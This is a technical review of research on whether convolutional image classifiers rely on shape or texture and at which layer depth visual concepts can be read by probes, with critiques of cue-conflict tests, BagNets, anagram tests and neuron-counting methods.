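A local contour fits into a small receptive field. Finding the silhouette requires deciding whether each position belongs to the object, which may take a lot of context at positions inside the body. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), which reports measurements for each stage of a ResNet, defines shape as a class-agnostic silhouette, meaning a mask that marks the object but not its class. Geirhos and colleagues use "shape" more broadly to include contours inside the outline that describe the object's three-dimensional form.

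The arrangement of parts depends on relations between distant positions. A silhouette preserves much of this arrangement, but a network can respond to pieces of the outline without detecting how they fit together. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested this with silhouettes. When they disrupted the global shape but kept the local features, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks kept giving the same labels. When they altered the local contours but kept the global shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks failed.

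Baker and colleagues concluded that networks can access local edge relations but not global shape. The experiment supports a claim about what the networks *use*. As they point out, shape information could also be latent, meaning that the networks capture it but other cues override it.

### Stripes, honeycombs and golf balls

Zebra stripes are the usual example of a texture, but each stripe is also a pair of contours. The stripes on the legs run in a different direction from those on the flank, so their statistics vary across the animal. Baker and colleagues suspected that networks don't distinguish an object's outline from its other edges. If so, the boundary between a black and a white stripe may activate the same early filters as the boundary between the zebra and the grass.

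*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) classes a honeycomb as a texture because it remains recognisable when cut into small patches of different sizes. But a honeycomb is also a regular lattice, a kind of pattern that Gram matrices capture badly, and each of its cells is a hexagon, which most people would call a shape.

Geirhos and colleagues count an image region as a texture if its statistics are the same throughout. They accept that, under this definition, a single dimple on a golf ball is a small round shape while hundreds of them form a texture. For objects without a distinctive surface, they used many copies of the object as its texture, such as bottles side by side.

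In a Navon figure, a large letter made of small copies of another letter, shape and texture differ only in scale. The large letter is the shape, and the small letters are the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small one. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so these architectures can learn shape in this sense.

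One apparent way to separate shape from texture is to fill one object's silhouette with another object's surface. Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 on 40 such images, including a camel with zebra skin and a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The network's top guess was the object that supplied the shape in 5 cases, the object that supplied the texture in 4, and neither in the other 31. When they compared only the probabilities of those two labels, the texture label was more probable for 17 of the 20 animals but only 6 of the 20 artefacts.

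*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, summarises the result as the networks classifying by texture when the two cues conflicted, but this matches the results for the animals and not those for the artefacts. The filled camel also has a camel's local contours along its edge, so even if a network classified it as a camel, that wouldn't show that the network had detected the arrangement of its parts.

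### The cue-conflict test

The cue-conflict test of Geirhos and colleagues became the best-known evidence against the view, common in 2018, that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 texture images from the same 16 categories, all of which four standard networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer based on Gram matrices to apply the textures to the objects, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. Of the 1,280 resulting images, 1,200 had a shape from one category and a texture from another. Ten people saw the images briefly and chose a category by clicking an icon.

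The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Training a ResNet-50 on Stylized ImageNet raised its shape bias to 81%.

The formula ignores every answer that matches neither cue. In Hermann and colleagues' version of the test, ResNet-50's answer matched the shape for 11.7% of images, the texture for 48.4%, and neither for about 40%. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%.

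Hermann and colleagues also showed how much the score depends on training, so the bias is not a fixed property of convolution. Standard training crops photographs at random, which often cuts off part of the object's outline. With larger crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

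### Recognising objects from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify images from local cues alone. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s with many of the 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters, which limits the receptive field to 9, 17 or 33 pixels, even in the last layer. The network scores each patch separately and averages the scores, so it can't use their arrangement, and an image of five separate wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle.

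Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50 on both kinds of image. The figures are the percentage of images for which the correct class was among the top five guesses:

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0 | 10.0 |

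A 33-pixel patch is about as wide as the receptive field at the end of stage 1 in an ordinary ResNet-50. Patches of this size contain enough information to classify most ImageNet images if a deep network processes them. Late layers could therefore perform better than early ones by processing the same small patches further, without using a larger part of the object.

But small patches can contain shape as well as texture. When Brendel and Bethge looked at the most informative ones, they found flamingo beaks, the letters on book covers, and the fingers of anglers holding up a fish. Much of the evidence lay along the edges of objects. The success of BagNets shows that *local* cues, which include local shape, are often sufficient.

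Ordinary networks behave somewhat like BagNets. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs using Gram matrices, VGG-16's accuracy dropped only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also found that image parts more than 30 pixels apart had few joint effects on VGG-16's output. These effects were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks, so the comparison fits VGG-16 best.

### Removing one cue at a time

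Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the transferred "texture" in the cue-conflict images includes colour and pieces of contour. They also object that it fills the background, so the texture category takes up more of the image than the shape category. Finally, they note that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose the shape category.

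Independent work supports the objection about the background. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) measured the bias with a procedure closer to the one psychologists use with children. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, took images from that line of work in which the texture stops at the object's outline. Without any change to the networks, shape bias rose consistently across 86 of them, by about as much as training on stylized images raised it in the standard test.

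Burgert and colleagues dropped the conflict altogether. They collected 800 photographs from 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces; for local shape, they used a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but tends to preserve edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of accuracy on the original images:

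| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The same smoothing caused large losses in ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial images, so the method can detect strong reliance on texture.

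The size of the drops is harder to interpret because the treatments weren't equally strong. In the study's own validation, smoothing left 52% of the texture measure, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape measure. ResNet-50 might have lost much more than a fifth of its accuracy if smoothing had removed most of the texture. Shuffling left the texture measure at exactly 100%, but that measure reflects local contrast and fine detail, so it doesn't capture the break in the stripes where a cut crosses a zebra's flank.

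Pieces 75 pixels wide were nearly enough for the basic ResNet-50, but the finer grid's 37-pixel pieces were not. Much of what the network relied on was therefore probably too large for a receptive field in stage 1 (35 pixels) but small enough for one in stage 2 (91 pixels). The finer grid also creates more artificial edges, which may explain part of the difference. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts can affect the results.

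### Separate images for each cue

Kim, Lee and colleagues agree that the original test exaggerates texture bias, but they criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture. In their study with 88 people, agreement about the texture category of cue-conflict images was poor, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement about shape was 0.73. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choosing among all 1,000 classes recognised the shape in 4% of these images and the texture in 21%.

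Their replacement, called REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate images. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The score for each image is one divided by the rank the network gives the correct label, so second place scores 1/2. The texture preference is the average score on the texture images divided by the sum of the shape and texture averages. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

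Reporting the two averages separately is a clear improvement, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures would otherwise look the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The figure of 0.49 is close to one half partly because Kim, Lee and colleagues chose categories whose cues both people and networks could recognise, and aimed for a balance between the two sets. The result shows that ResNet-50 can recognise clean examples of both cues, but not which cue it follows in a photograph that contains both.

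### The same pieces in a different order

None of these tests isolates the arrangement of parts. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) raised this problem in its title, since a network might ignore a transferred style without registering how an object's parts fit together. The visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues address it directly. An image generator produces 16 square pieces that can be arranged to form either of two animals, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both images use the same pieces, so a network can't tell them apart just by counting local patterns.

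The test has 72 such pairs and nine animal categories. A network gets credit only if it names both animals in a pair, so guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs. ResNet-50 scored 16.67%, or 12 pairs. The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so networks probably can't solve the task from the seams between neighbouring pieces. The best vision transformers came close to human performance. Two transformers of the same size, with ImageNet accuracies of about 75% and 76%, scored 77.78% and 23.61%. The one that scored higher on this test had learned from images paired with text. So the ability depends heavily on training and can't be judged from ImageNet accuracy.

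Training on stylized images raised networks' shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on their anagram scores. A higher shape bias can come from weaker texture cues or better use of local contours, without the network getting better at handling the whole arrangement.

ResNet-50 may still use arrangement to some extent, despite its low score. If its errors on the two images of a pair were independent, getting 16.67% of pairs right would mean getting about 41% of single images right, well above the 11% expected from guessing. The images also look like paintings, while the network was trained on photographs. Still, the result is consistent with the findings of Baker and colleagues and of Burgert and colleagues. Older convolutional networks make limited use of global arrangement, and much of the dispute over "texture bias" is about whether to call the local cues they use texture or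 shape.

### From the output to the inner layers

These measures describe the network's answers, which depend on how heavily it weights texture and shape. Suppose that for every cue-conflict image, a network's last layer adds 3 points to the texture category's score and 2 points to the shape category's score. The network would always answer with the texture category, so its shape bias would be 0%. A probe could still identify the correct shape category every time from the smaller contribution.

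Hermann and colleagues found something similar in real networks. They trained linear probes on the layers of frozen networks to identify the shape or texture category of cue-conflict images. Guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probes identified the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in 65.6%, while AlexNet's own output matched the shape in 19.3% and the texture in 32.1%. At the end of ResNet-50's stage 4, the probes reached 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Probes identified shape less accurately after ResNet-50's final averaging step and in AlexNet's fully connected layers.

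The gap between probes and outputs may exist partly because the probes had trained on cue-conflict images and the networks' output layers had not. But the results show that a network whose output is biased toward texture can still contain shape information.

Probing results don't show which kind of shape the layers contain. A probe can identify the category "cat" from the contour of an ear, without information about where the ear is relative to the tail. Doshi and colleagues compared the activations for pairs of anagram images in ResNet-50. At every layer, including the last, activations were more similar for two images made of the same pieces than for two images of the same animal. In a large transformer that did well on anagrams, images of the same animal were the more similar pair in the later layers. However, similarity scores mostly reflect whatever dominates the activations, so a probe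 might still find the arrangement of the pieces in ResNet-50 as a weaker signal.

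## Which concepts can be read at which depth

According to a common rule of thumb, the early layers of a convolutional network detect edges and textures, and the later ones detect shapes and objects. This rule can mean that textures are easier to read than objects within an early layer, or that textures are easier to read in early layers than in late ones. In a made-up example, probes on an early layer score 60% for textures and 20% for objects, and probes on a late layer score 90% for textures and 85% for objects. The first claim is then true, but the second is false because the probes read textures better in the late layer.

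An analyst who chooses an early layer to look for stripes relies on the second claim, but the best-known early evidence for the rule supports only the first.

### Single filters as detectors

That evidence comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which tested every filter against the 1,197 concepts in Broden. For each filter, it took the regions where activation was above the 0.5% threshold that Net2Vec later adopted, and calculated their IoU with each concept's labelled regions. The filter counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This is a low cutoff, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass it if they share only 8 pixels (8 / 192 is 0.042). A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

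Bau and colleagues compared the five convolutional layers of two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of scenes. Colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, and the fifth had more detectors for objects and parts. The network trained on scenes had more detectors for high-level concepts, so the mix of detectors depends on the training task as well as on depth.

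The counts also depend on which labels are available. Broden has 818 labels for objects and parts but only 58 for colours and textures, so a filter for a particular kind of edge may have no suitable label. When people checked the method's labels for the network trained on scenes, they accepted 37% in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure to a shortage of suitable low-level concepts in Broden. The fifth layer also has more chances to match a concept because it has 256 filters, while the first has only 96.

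A more basic limit is that the method looks at one filter at a time. Bau and colleagues rotated the fifth layer's activations at random, so that each of the 256 channels became a weighted mixture of all of them. This rotation can be reversed exactly, so it loses no information, and the best linear probe would be just as accurate afterwards. Yet the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The counts therefore show where single filters detect concepts, not everywhere a probe could read them. A layer with no detector for "dog" could still represent dogs through a combination of filters.

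### Combinations of filters

Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec probes avoid this problem by using a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer. In the first layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the combination marked the concept's region at least as well as the best single filter for 91.6% of concepts. Even for a concept as simple as a colour, it scored up to four times higher than the best single filter.

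This share fell with depth, to 75.7% in the fifth layer. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the failures to concepts with few training images and to very small objects, which are hard to outline on a coarse grid. When the probe only had to detect whether the concept was present anywhere in the picture, the share was nearly the same in the first layer (87.8%) and the fifth (88.1%).

Average scores generally rose with depth on both tasks. The notable exception was colour, which a probe can read almost directly from the pixels. Fong and Vedaldi report no such exception for textures, although they could test textures only on the whole-image task. Part of the rise on that task may come from layer size, because the probe received one average per filter, or 64 numbers in the first layer and 256 in the fifth.

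Colour was still readable in the fifth layer, but reading it took many filters. When Fong and Vedaldi limited the number of filters a probe could use to mark a region, probes for parts and materials did best with 8 and probes for objects with 16, while probes for colours needed 128.

Most of these categories fit the refined pattern, in which a concept gets easier to read with depth. Colour may be closer to the kept pattern, in which the same information stays readable throughout, but confirming this would take a joint probe on several layers.

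### Stripes, zigzags and dots

*Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* tests textures more directly. It trained CAVs to distinguish each of three Broden patterns from the other two in seven layers of three ImageNet classifiers, using 80 images per pattern for training and 20 for testing.

The table shows F1 scores, averaged over 15 fittings. F1 combines the share of flagged images that show the pattern with the share of images with the pattern that the probe flags. A probe that flagged every image would score 0.5.

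| Network | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| EfficientNet | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In all three networks, the patterns were hardest to read in the first layer tested and easiest in one of the last two. In ResNet-50, the first layer tested belongs to stage 1 and the last two to stage 4. These results fit the refined pattern and contradict the claim that early layers are the best place to look for textures.

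The test may be somewhat unfair to early layers. The probes in the table used only the average of each activation map. A zigzag consists of short straight strokes, and a filter with a small receptive field may respond to them much as it does to stripes, so averages could hide the difference. But the scores also rose with depth when the probes used the full maps, from 0.37 to 0.98 in EfficientNet and from about 0.72 to 0.97 in ResNet-50. Full maps put early layers at a different disadvantage, because their maps contain hundreds of thousands of activations and the probes were trained on at most a few hundred images. In ResNet-50, the scores also come from convolutions inside the blocks, before the skip connection adds the block's input, so they may understate what can be read from the whole stage.

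These results seem to conflict with those of Nicolson and colleagues, whose probes for "striped" scored above 96% in every layer of ResNet-50 they tested. The choice of negative images may explain much of the difference. A probe may need little more than a detector for repeated parallel edges, which an early layer can supply, to distinguish stripes from assorted photographs, but it needs information about how the edges join up to distinguish them from zigzags. Probes for the same texture can therefore score well in every layer on an easy test but improve in later layers on a harder one.

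All three patterns come from the texture labels in Broden, but the study seems to treat them as "composite shapes" of medium abstraction. It also leaves out the shallowest layers on the grounds that they mostly recognise colour and texture. One could defend the rule by arguing that patterns such as zigzags aren't really textures, but then the rule applies only to patterns much simpler than the ones analysts usually look for, such as a zebra's stripes.

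The study also probed object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. The concepts were human heads, torsos and legs, cut out of photographs and pasted onto random noise. In a detector called SSD, F1 rose from 0.67 in the first of ten layers to 0.96 in the sixth, then fell to 0.86 in the last. In another, Faster R-CNN, it peaked at 0.95 in the ninth layer. The best depth for reading a body part therefore varies between networks.

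### A frequency pattern and snakes

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared two concepts with very different profiles. The first, "high-low frequency", is a boundary between fine detail and a smooth area, such as fur against a plain background. The second is "snake". They fitted linear probes to several layers of ResNet-18s trained on a tenth of ImageNet.

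Accuracy for snakes rose through to the end of the network, while accuracy for the frequency pattern peaked in the middle layers. Konz and colleagues suggest that after stage 3 the network merges this pattern into higher-level concepts related to the classes.

Both profiles partly reflect where the labels came from. The snake images belong to 17 ImageNet classes that the network had learned to classify, so one would expect the concept to be easiest to read near the output. The images for the frequency pattern were those that most strongly activated certain filters in an intermediate layer of GoogLeNet, which makes a peak in the middle of another network less surprising. The exact shape of the frequency-pattern curve is uncertain because there were only 20 test images, so each one changes a probe's accuracy by five percentage points.

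Snakes fit the refined pattern. The frequency pattern comes closest in these studies to the local pattern, in which a single layer makes the concept readable, but it is a weak example because the concept was fairly readable throughout the network.

Konz and colleagues also estimated which of the network's training images had contributed most to each probe's answers. For the snake probe at the end of stage 1, these were images with textures common in snakes, whereas for probes deeper in the network they were pictures of whole snakes. This fits the rule of thumb quite well. The probes seem to have relied on different evidence at different depths, even though they had the same label.

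The later layers still represented the textures, though. When Konz and colleagues limited a stage 3 probe to a few activations, almost all the images with the highest and lowest influence had a honeycomb-like texture that resembled snake scales. Whether a probe relies on texture can therefore depend on the probe as well as the layer.

The study originally used concepts from Broden, but probes trained on Broden images did not work well on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This calls for caution about the results for stripes and zigzags, and about those of Network Dissection and Net2Vec. The profiles show where in a network a concept can be read from Broden's examples, which may not be where it can be read from other pictures.

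All of these probes were linear, so late layers might look better only because they make concepts linearly separable. Bíla and Farkaš, in *In Search of Meaning*, used probes with curved boundaries on a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. Average accuracy over four visual concepts still rose towards the output. This was a pilot study on a very simple task, but it suggests that the advantage of late layers isn't limited to linear probes.

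### Shape and texture labels for the same images

Comparisons of stripes with snakes use different images for each, so one set may simply be easier to classify. Hermann and colleagues avoided this problem by training probes for both shape and texture on the same cue-conflict pictures. If textures were easier to read than shapes in early layers, probes on those layers should have identified the texture category more accurately than the shape category.

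In AlexNet, by contrast, shape was more readable than texture throughout the convolutional layers, by about 12 points in the last one. In ResNet-50, Hermann and colleagues probed only the end of the network, where texture was more readable by about 15 points. The AlexNet result contradicts even the weaker claim that texture is more readable than shape within early layers, and the ResNet-50 result shows that texture can be highly readable in the last stage.

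The shape and texture scores are still not perfectly comparable. Each shape category is based on ten photographs and each texture category on only three, so the texture probes had less variety to learn from. Hermann and colleagues also advise caution in comparing the scores on these images, because nobody knows how accurately even an ideal method could recover each label.

The training procedure may also have increased shape's lead. The networks in this experiment had learned from central crops of photographs instead of the usual random ones, which raised AlexNet's shape bias from 28.2% to 37.5% and ResNet-50's from 19.5% to 28.4%. An AlexNet trained on random crops might therefore show a smaller lead.

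Shape accuracy declines after the convolutional layers, and none of the four patterns includes such a late decline. One likely reason for the decline in ResNet-50 is that the final averaging step removes information about position, which matters for the arrangement of an object's parts.

### Objects in newer networks

In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) tested how well six newer networks represent objects at different depths. Their method, LoCE, is a variant of Net2Vec that fits a separate vector to each image. They then calculate the IoU on that same image. Their main test used 3,212 outlines of people, vehicles and animals from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

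In the convolutional classifiers, the scores hardly changed with depth. They stayed between 0.61 and 0.67 in all seven tested layers of MobileNetV3, and between 0.60 and 0.65 in the first seven tested layers of EfficientNet before dropping to 0.54 in the eighth. However, all these layers come from the middle or later parts of the networks. In shallower layers, Mikriukov and colleagues often saw grainy patches in the predicted outlines, which they attribute to small receptive fields and primitive features.

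Similar scores across layers suggest that later layers keep the concept, but this conclusion is unsafe when each vector is tested on the image it was fitted to. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last EfficientNet layer in the test has 320 filters and only 49 positions. With 320 adjustable weights, a vector can normally reproduce any pattern on 49 positions, even if the network has learned nothing about the object. The score then mostly measures how closely a 7 × 7 grid can match the object's outline. A linear model can overfit when it has more weights than positions to fit, although Mikriukov and colleagues argue that it is too simple to do so.

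A stricter test is to fit one vector to all images of a concept, as the original Net2Vec does. Mikriukov and colleagues ran both versions on three layers of each network:

| Network | Vector | Middle layer | Deeper layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | one per image | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| EfficientNet | shared | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| MobileNetV3 | one per image | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
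| MobileNetV3 | shared | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| YOLOv5 (detector) | one per image | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| YOLOv5 (detector) | shared | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With one vector shared across images, the scores rise with depth. In EfficientNet's middle layer, a combination of filters chosen for each image does much better than a shared one, but by the last layer there is almost no difference. The network seems to gradually bring different pictures of an object, such as a bus, into a common form that one vector can detect.

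A retrieval test supports this interpretation for the classifiers. Mikriukov and colleagues took the vector fitted to one image, found the five most similar vectors from other images, and scored how well these matched the first image's category. In EfficientNet, the score rose from 0.34 in the middle layer to 0.61 in the last. In YOLOv5, it peaked at 0.65 in the deeper layer and fell to 0.53 in the last, so the last layer isn't always the best one for reading concepts, even for whole objects.

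### Drops that come from the architecture

A dip in a depth profile can come from a layer's role in the architecture rather than from a change in how the network represents the concept. In YOLOv5, the LoCE score falls from 0.67 to 0.54 in one layer and returns to 0.67 in the next layer tested. Mikriukov and colleagues point out that this layer has the network's lowest resolution, that other connections bypass it, and that it is mainly used to detect very large objects.

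A control experiment in the same study suggests that the fitting procedure also caused much of the apparent loss, because it compared outlines too coarsely for small objects. In a sample of 950 images, the fitting failed completely in this layer for 22.2%. Doubling the width and height at which the method compares outlines reduced the failures to 6.5% and raised the layer's score from 0.55 to 0.62, while the previous layer's score barely changed.

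A drop in DETR, a detector that combines a ResNet-50 with a transformer, is similarly hard to interpret. The score falls from 0.75 to 0.64 at the layer that reduces 2,048 channels to 256 before the transformer. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that this reduction erases part of what the network has learned. But the previous measurement comes from ResNet-50's stage 3, and stage 4, which lies in between, halves the resolution. The drop could therefore come from the coarser grid, the smaller number of channels, or both.

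The receptive field also matters, as a brief comparison with vision transformers shows. In a standard vision transformer, every position can use the whole image from the first layer. Its scores start at 0.65, stay almost level through the first half of the network and then fall to 0.52. SWIN, a transformer whose early layers only combine information within small windows, starts at 0.03 and reaches 0.61 in the fourth of five layers tested. The windows may not fully explain the low starting score, because the fitting failed for most images in SWIN's first layer.

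### The evidence cited for spread concepts

*GCPV*, the paper that presents texture and shape as spread across layers, cites *Net2Vec* in support. But *Net2Vec* probed each layer separately and never combined layers, so its results can't show that a concept needs several layers at once.

*GCPV* also cites Schwalbe's 2021 work on size invariance, which Mikriukov and colleagues cite for the point that low resolution and small receptive fields reduce Net2Vec's scores. This is a good reason to choose the layer carefully, but a concept that is hard to read on a coarse grid isn't necessarily divided between layers.

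The depth profiles support a weaker claim, that different concepts are easiest to read in different layers. An analyst interested in both snakes and boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas might well want a late layer for snakes and a middle layer for the boundaries. That would be a reason to use two layers in one analysis, even if a single layer were enough for each concept.

The results for snakes come closest to suggesting that a concept is divided across layers. The probe at the end of stage 1 relied on skin-like textures, and later probes relied on whole snakes. If the early probe misses snakes with plain skin and the late probe misses close-ups that show only scales, a joint probe could recognise both kinds of picture and beat either probe alone. But scales may already be readable from the late layers, as the stage 3 probes with few activations suggest, and adding the early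 layer would then help little or not at all. Konz and colleagues did not test a joint probe, so we can't tell from their results which possibility is correct.

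## Shape and texture measured at each stage of a ResNet

Islam and colleagues trained probes to predict object silhouettes from single stages of a ResNet and from several stages together. In a separate experiment, they estimated how much of each stage responds to shape and how much to texture. They concluded from the two experiments that early stages contain some shape information that late stages don't.

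They count five stages in ResNet-50 because they include the network's opening convolution (f1) along with the four stages described earlier (f2 to f5).

### Estimating the share of shape neurons

For the first experiment, Islam and colleagues took photographs of single objects from PASCAL VOC, a collection with hand-drawn outlines, and repainted every photograph in the same five textures. A shape pair is two versions of one photograph in different textures, and a texture pair is two photographs from different categories in the same texture. If a neuron responds to shape, its activations for the two images should be correlated across shape pairs. A neuron here means a channel averaged over all positions, which is the definition *Maximizing Mutual Shape Information* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2022) gives for the last stage.

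For neuron i, with activations a and b for the two images of a pair, the correlation over many pairs is

ρ_i = Cov(a, b) / √(Var(a) × Var(b)).

If the activations follow a normal distribution, the correlation also gives a lower bound on their mutual information, −½ log(1 − ρ_i²). For example, if the correlation is 0.8, the mutual information is at least 0.74 bits.

The step from correlations to a number of neurons comes from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. It compares the shape and texture scores with a third, "residual" score for everything else, which is set to the maximum:

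shape share = exp(ρ_shape) / (exp(ρ_shape) + exp(ρ_texture) + exp(1))

This function is called a softmax. Here ρ_shape and ρ_texture are averages over all the neurons in the layer, as in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023). Islam and colleagues describe the scores as sums, but sums over 2,048 neurons would put almost everything in the residual category, so the published figures must come from averages.

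The table gives the shares for two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary ImageNet and one on Stylized ImageNet, where texture is unrelated to the class.

| Stage | Channels | Shape, ordinary (%) | Texture, ordinary (%) | Shape, stylized (%) | Texture, stylized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 64 | 12.5 | 42.2 | 12.5 | 42.2 |
| f2 | 256 | 14.1 | 40.2 | 14.1 | 40.6 |
| f3 | 512 | 14.6 | 39.5 | 14.8 | 39.5 |
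| f4 | 1,024 | 15.3 | 37.9 | 17.7 | 34.7 |
| f5 | 2,048 | 17.0 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 23.3 |

In the ordinary network, the shape share slowly gains on the texture share in later stages but is still only half as large at f5. Training on stylized images barely changes the first three stages and has its largest effect at f5, where the shape share becomes larger than the texture share. Most of this effect disappears if the network is trained on both kinds of image and then on ordinary images alone, which leaves a shape share of 18.4% at f5.

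Islam and colleagues also write that most shape neurons are in f5, which has 349 of about 625, or 56%. But f5 also has 52% of all the channels, so its high count mostly reflects its size.

In AlexNet, by contrast, the shape share rises from 17.0% in the first layer to 21.7% after the last convolutional layer, then falls to 18.0% in the second fully connected layer. Hermann and colleagues found the same late decline with linear probes, a quite different method.

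### What a share of 12.5% means

The formula gives a layer with a shape correlation of zero a shape share of between 15.5% and 21.2%, depending on its texture correlation. The first row therefore doesn't mean that an eighth of the neurons in f1 encode shape. In the ordinary network, f1 to f4 all score below this range, so their average shape correlations must be negative.

The way the pairs are built can explain this. The two images in a shape pair always have different textures, both drawn from the same set of five. If the first image has the texture that a neuron responds to most, the second can't have it, so the neuron's expected activation for the second image is below average. For a neuron that responds only to texture, the correlation over shape pairs is exactly −1/4.

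Putting −0.25 for shape and 1 for texture into the formula gives 12.5% and 43.7%, or 8.02 and 27.99 neurons in a layer of 64 channels. Esser and colleagues' method rounds down to whole neurons, which gives 8 and 27, or 12.5% and 42.2%, the published figures for f1. The published figures are therefore what one would expect from a layer whose channel averages contain no shape information.

BagNets support this reading. The version limited to patches 9 pixels wide can't detect an object's outline, yet 276 of its 2,048 neurons (13.5%) are counted as shape neurons, against 349 for the ordinary ResNet-50. Inverting the formula for f5 gives average correlations of −0.06 for shape and 0.62 for texture. After a rough correction for the −1/4 effect, about a tenth of the variation in f5's channel averages depends on which photograph is used, and about six tenths depends on the texture.

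The trend over depth remains after this correction, but the 12.5% isn't evidence of shape in f1, although Islam and colleagues use it that way. It also doesn't prove that f1 lacks shape information, because averaging the channels removes the positions of the edges.

The two images in a shape pair also share more than shape. They are versions of one photograph, so they have the same background, pose and silhouette, and every contour that the repainting preserves. *Maximizing Mutual Shape Information*, which uses the same correlation as a training objective, acknowledges that the objective also captures anything else the two images share, such as colour.

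Another limitation is that the shares add up to 100%, so there is no category for neurons that respond to both shape and texture. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, dealt with a similar problem in video networks, where the two factors were static appearance and change over time. They added a separate count, in which a neuron is "joint" if its correlation exceeds 0.5 for both factors and "residual" if it does so for neither, and found joint neurons.

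Sorting neurons into shape neurons and texture neurons may be the wrong approach. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) proposes that a layer's strongest responses carry structure and its weaker ones texture. It reports textures synthesised from VGG16's Gram matrices with and without the strongest responses, and concludes that object parts depended on those responses. If so, one filter could contribute to shape in one image and to texture in another. The evidence from these syntheses is mainly visual, though.

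### Later uses of the count

The count seems useful for ranking networks. Oliveira and colleagues applied it to the penultimate layer of 624 ImageNet models, including vision transformers. They divided the shape share by the sum of the shape and texture shares, and this ratio correlated at 0.66 with the models' shape bias on cue-conflict images. The two measures used different images, which makes the agreement more convincing.

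They also found that models with more shape neurons had fewer texture neurons (a correlation of −0.91), and took this as evidence that the two compete. Some of this correlation is automatic, because raising one share in a softmax lowers the others.

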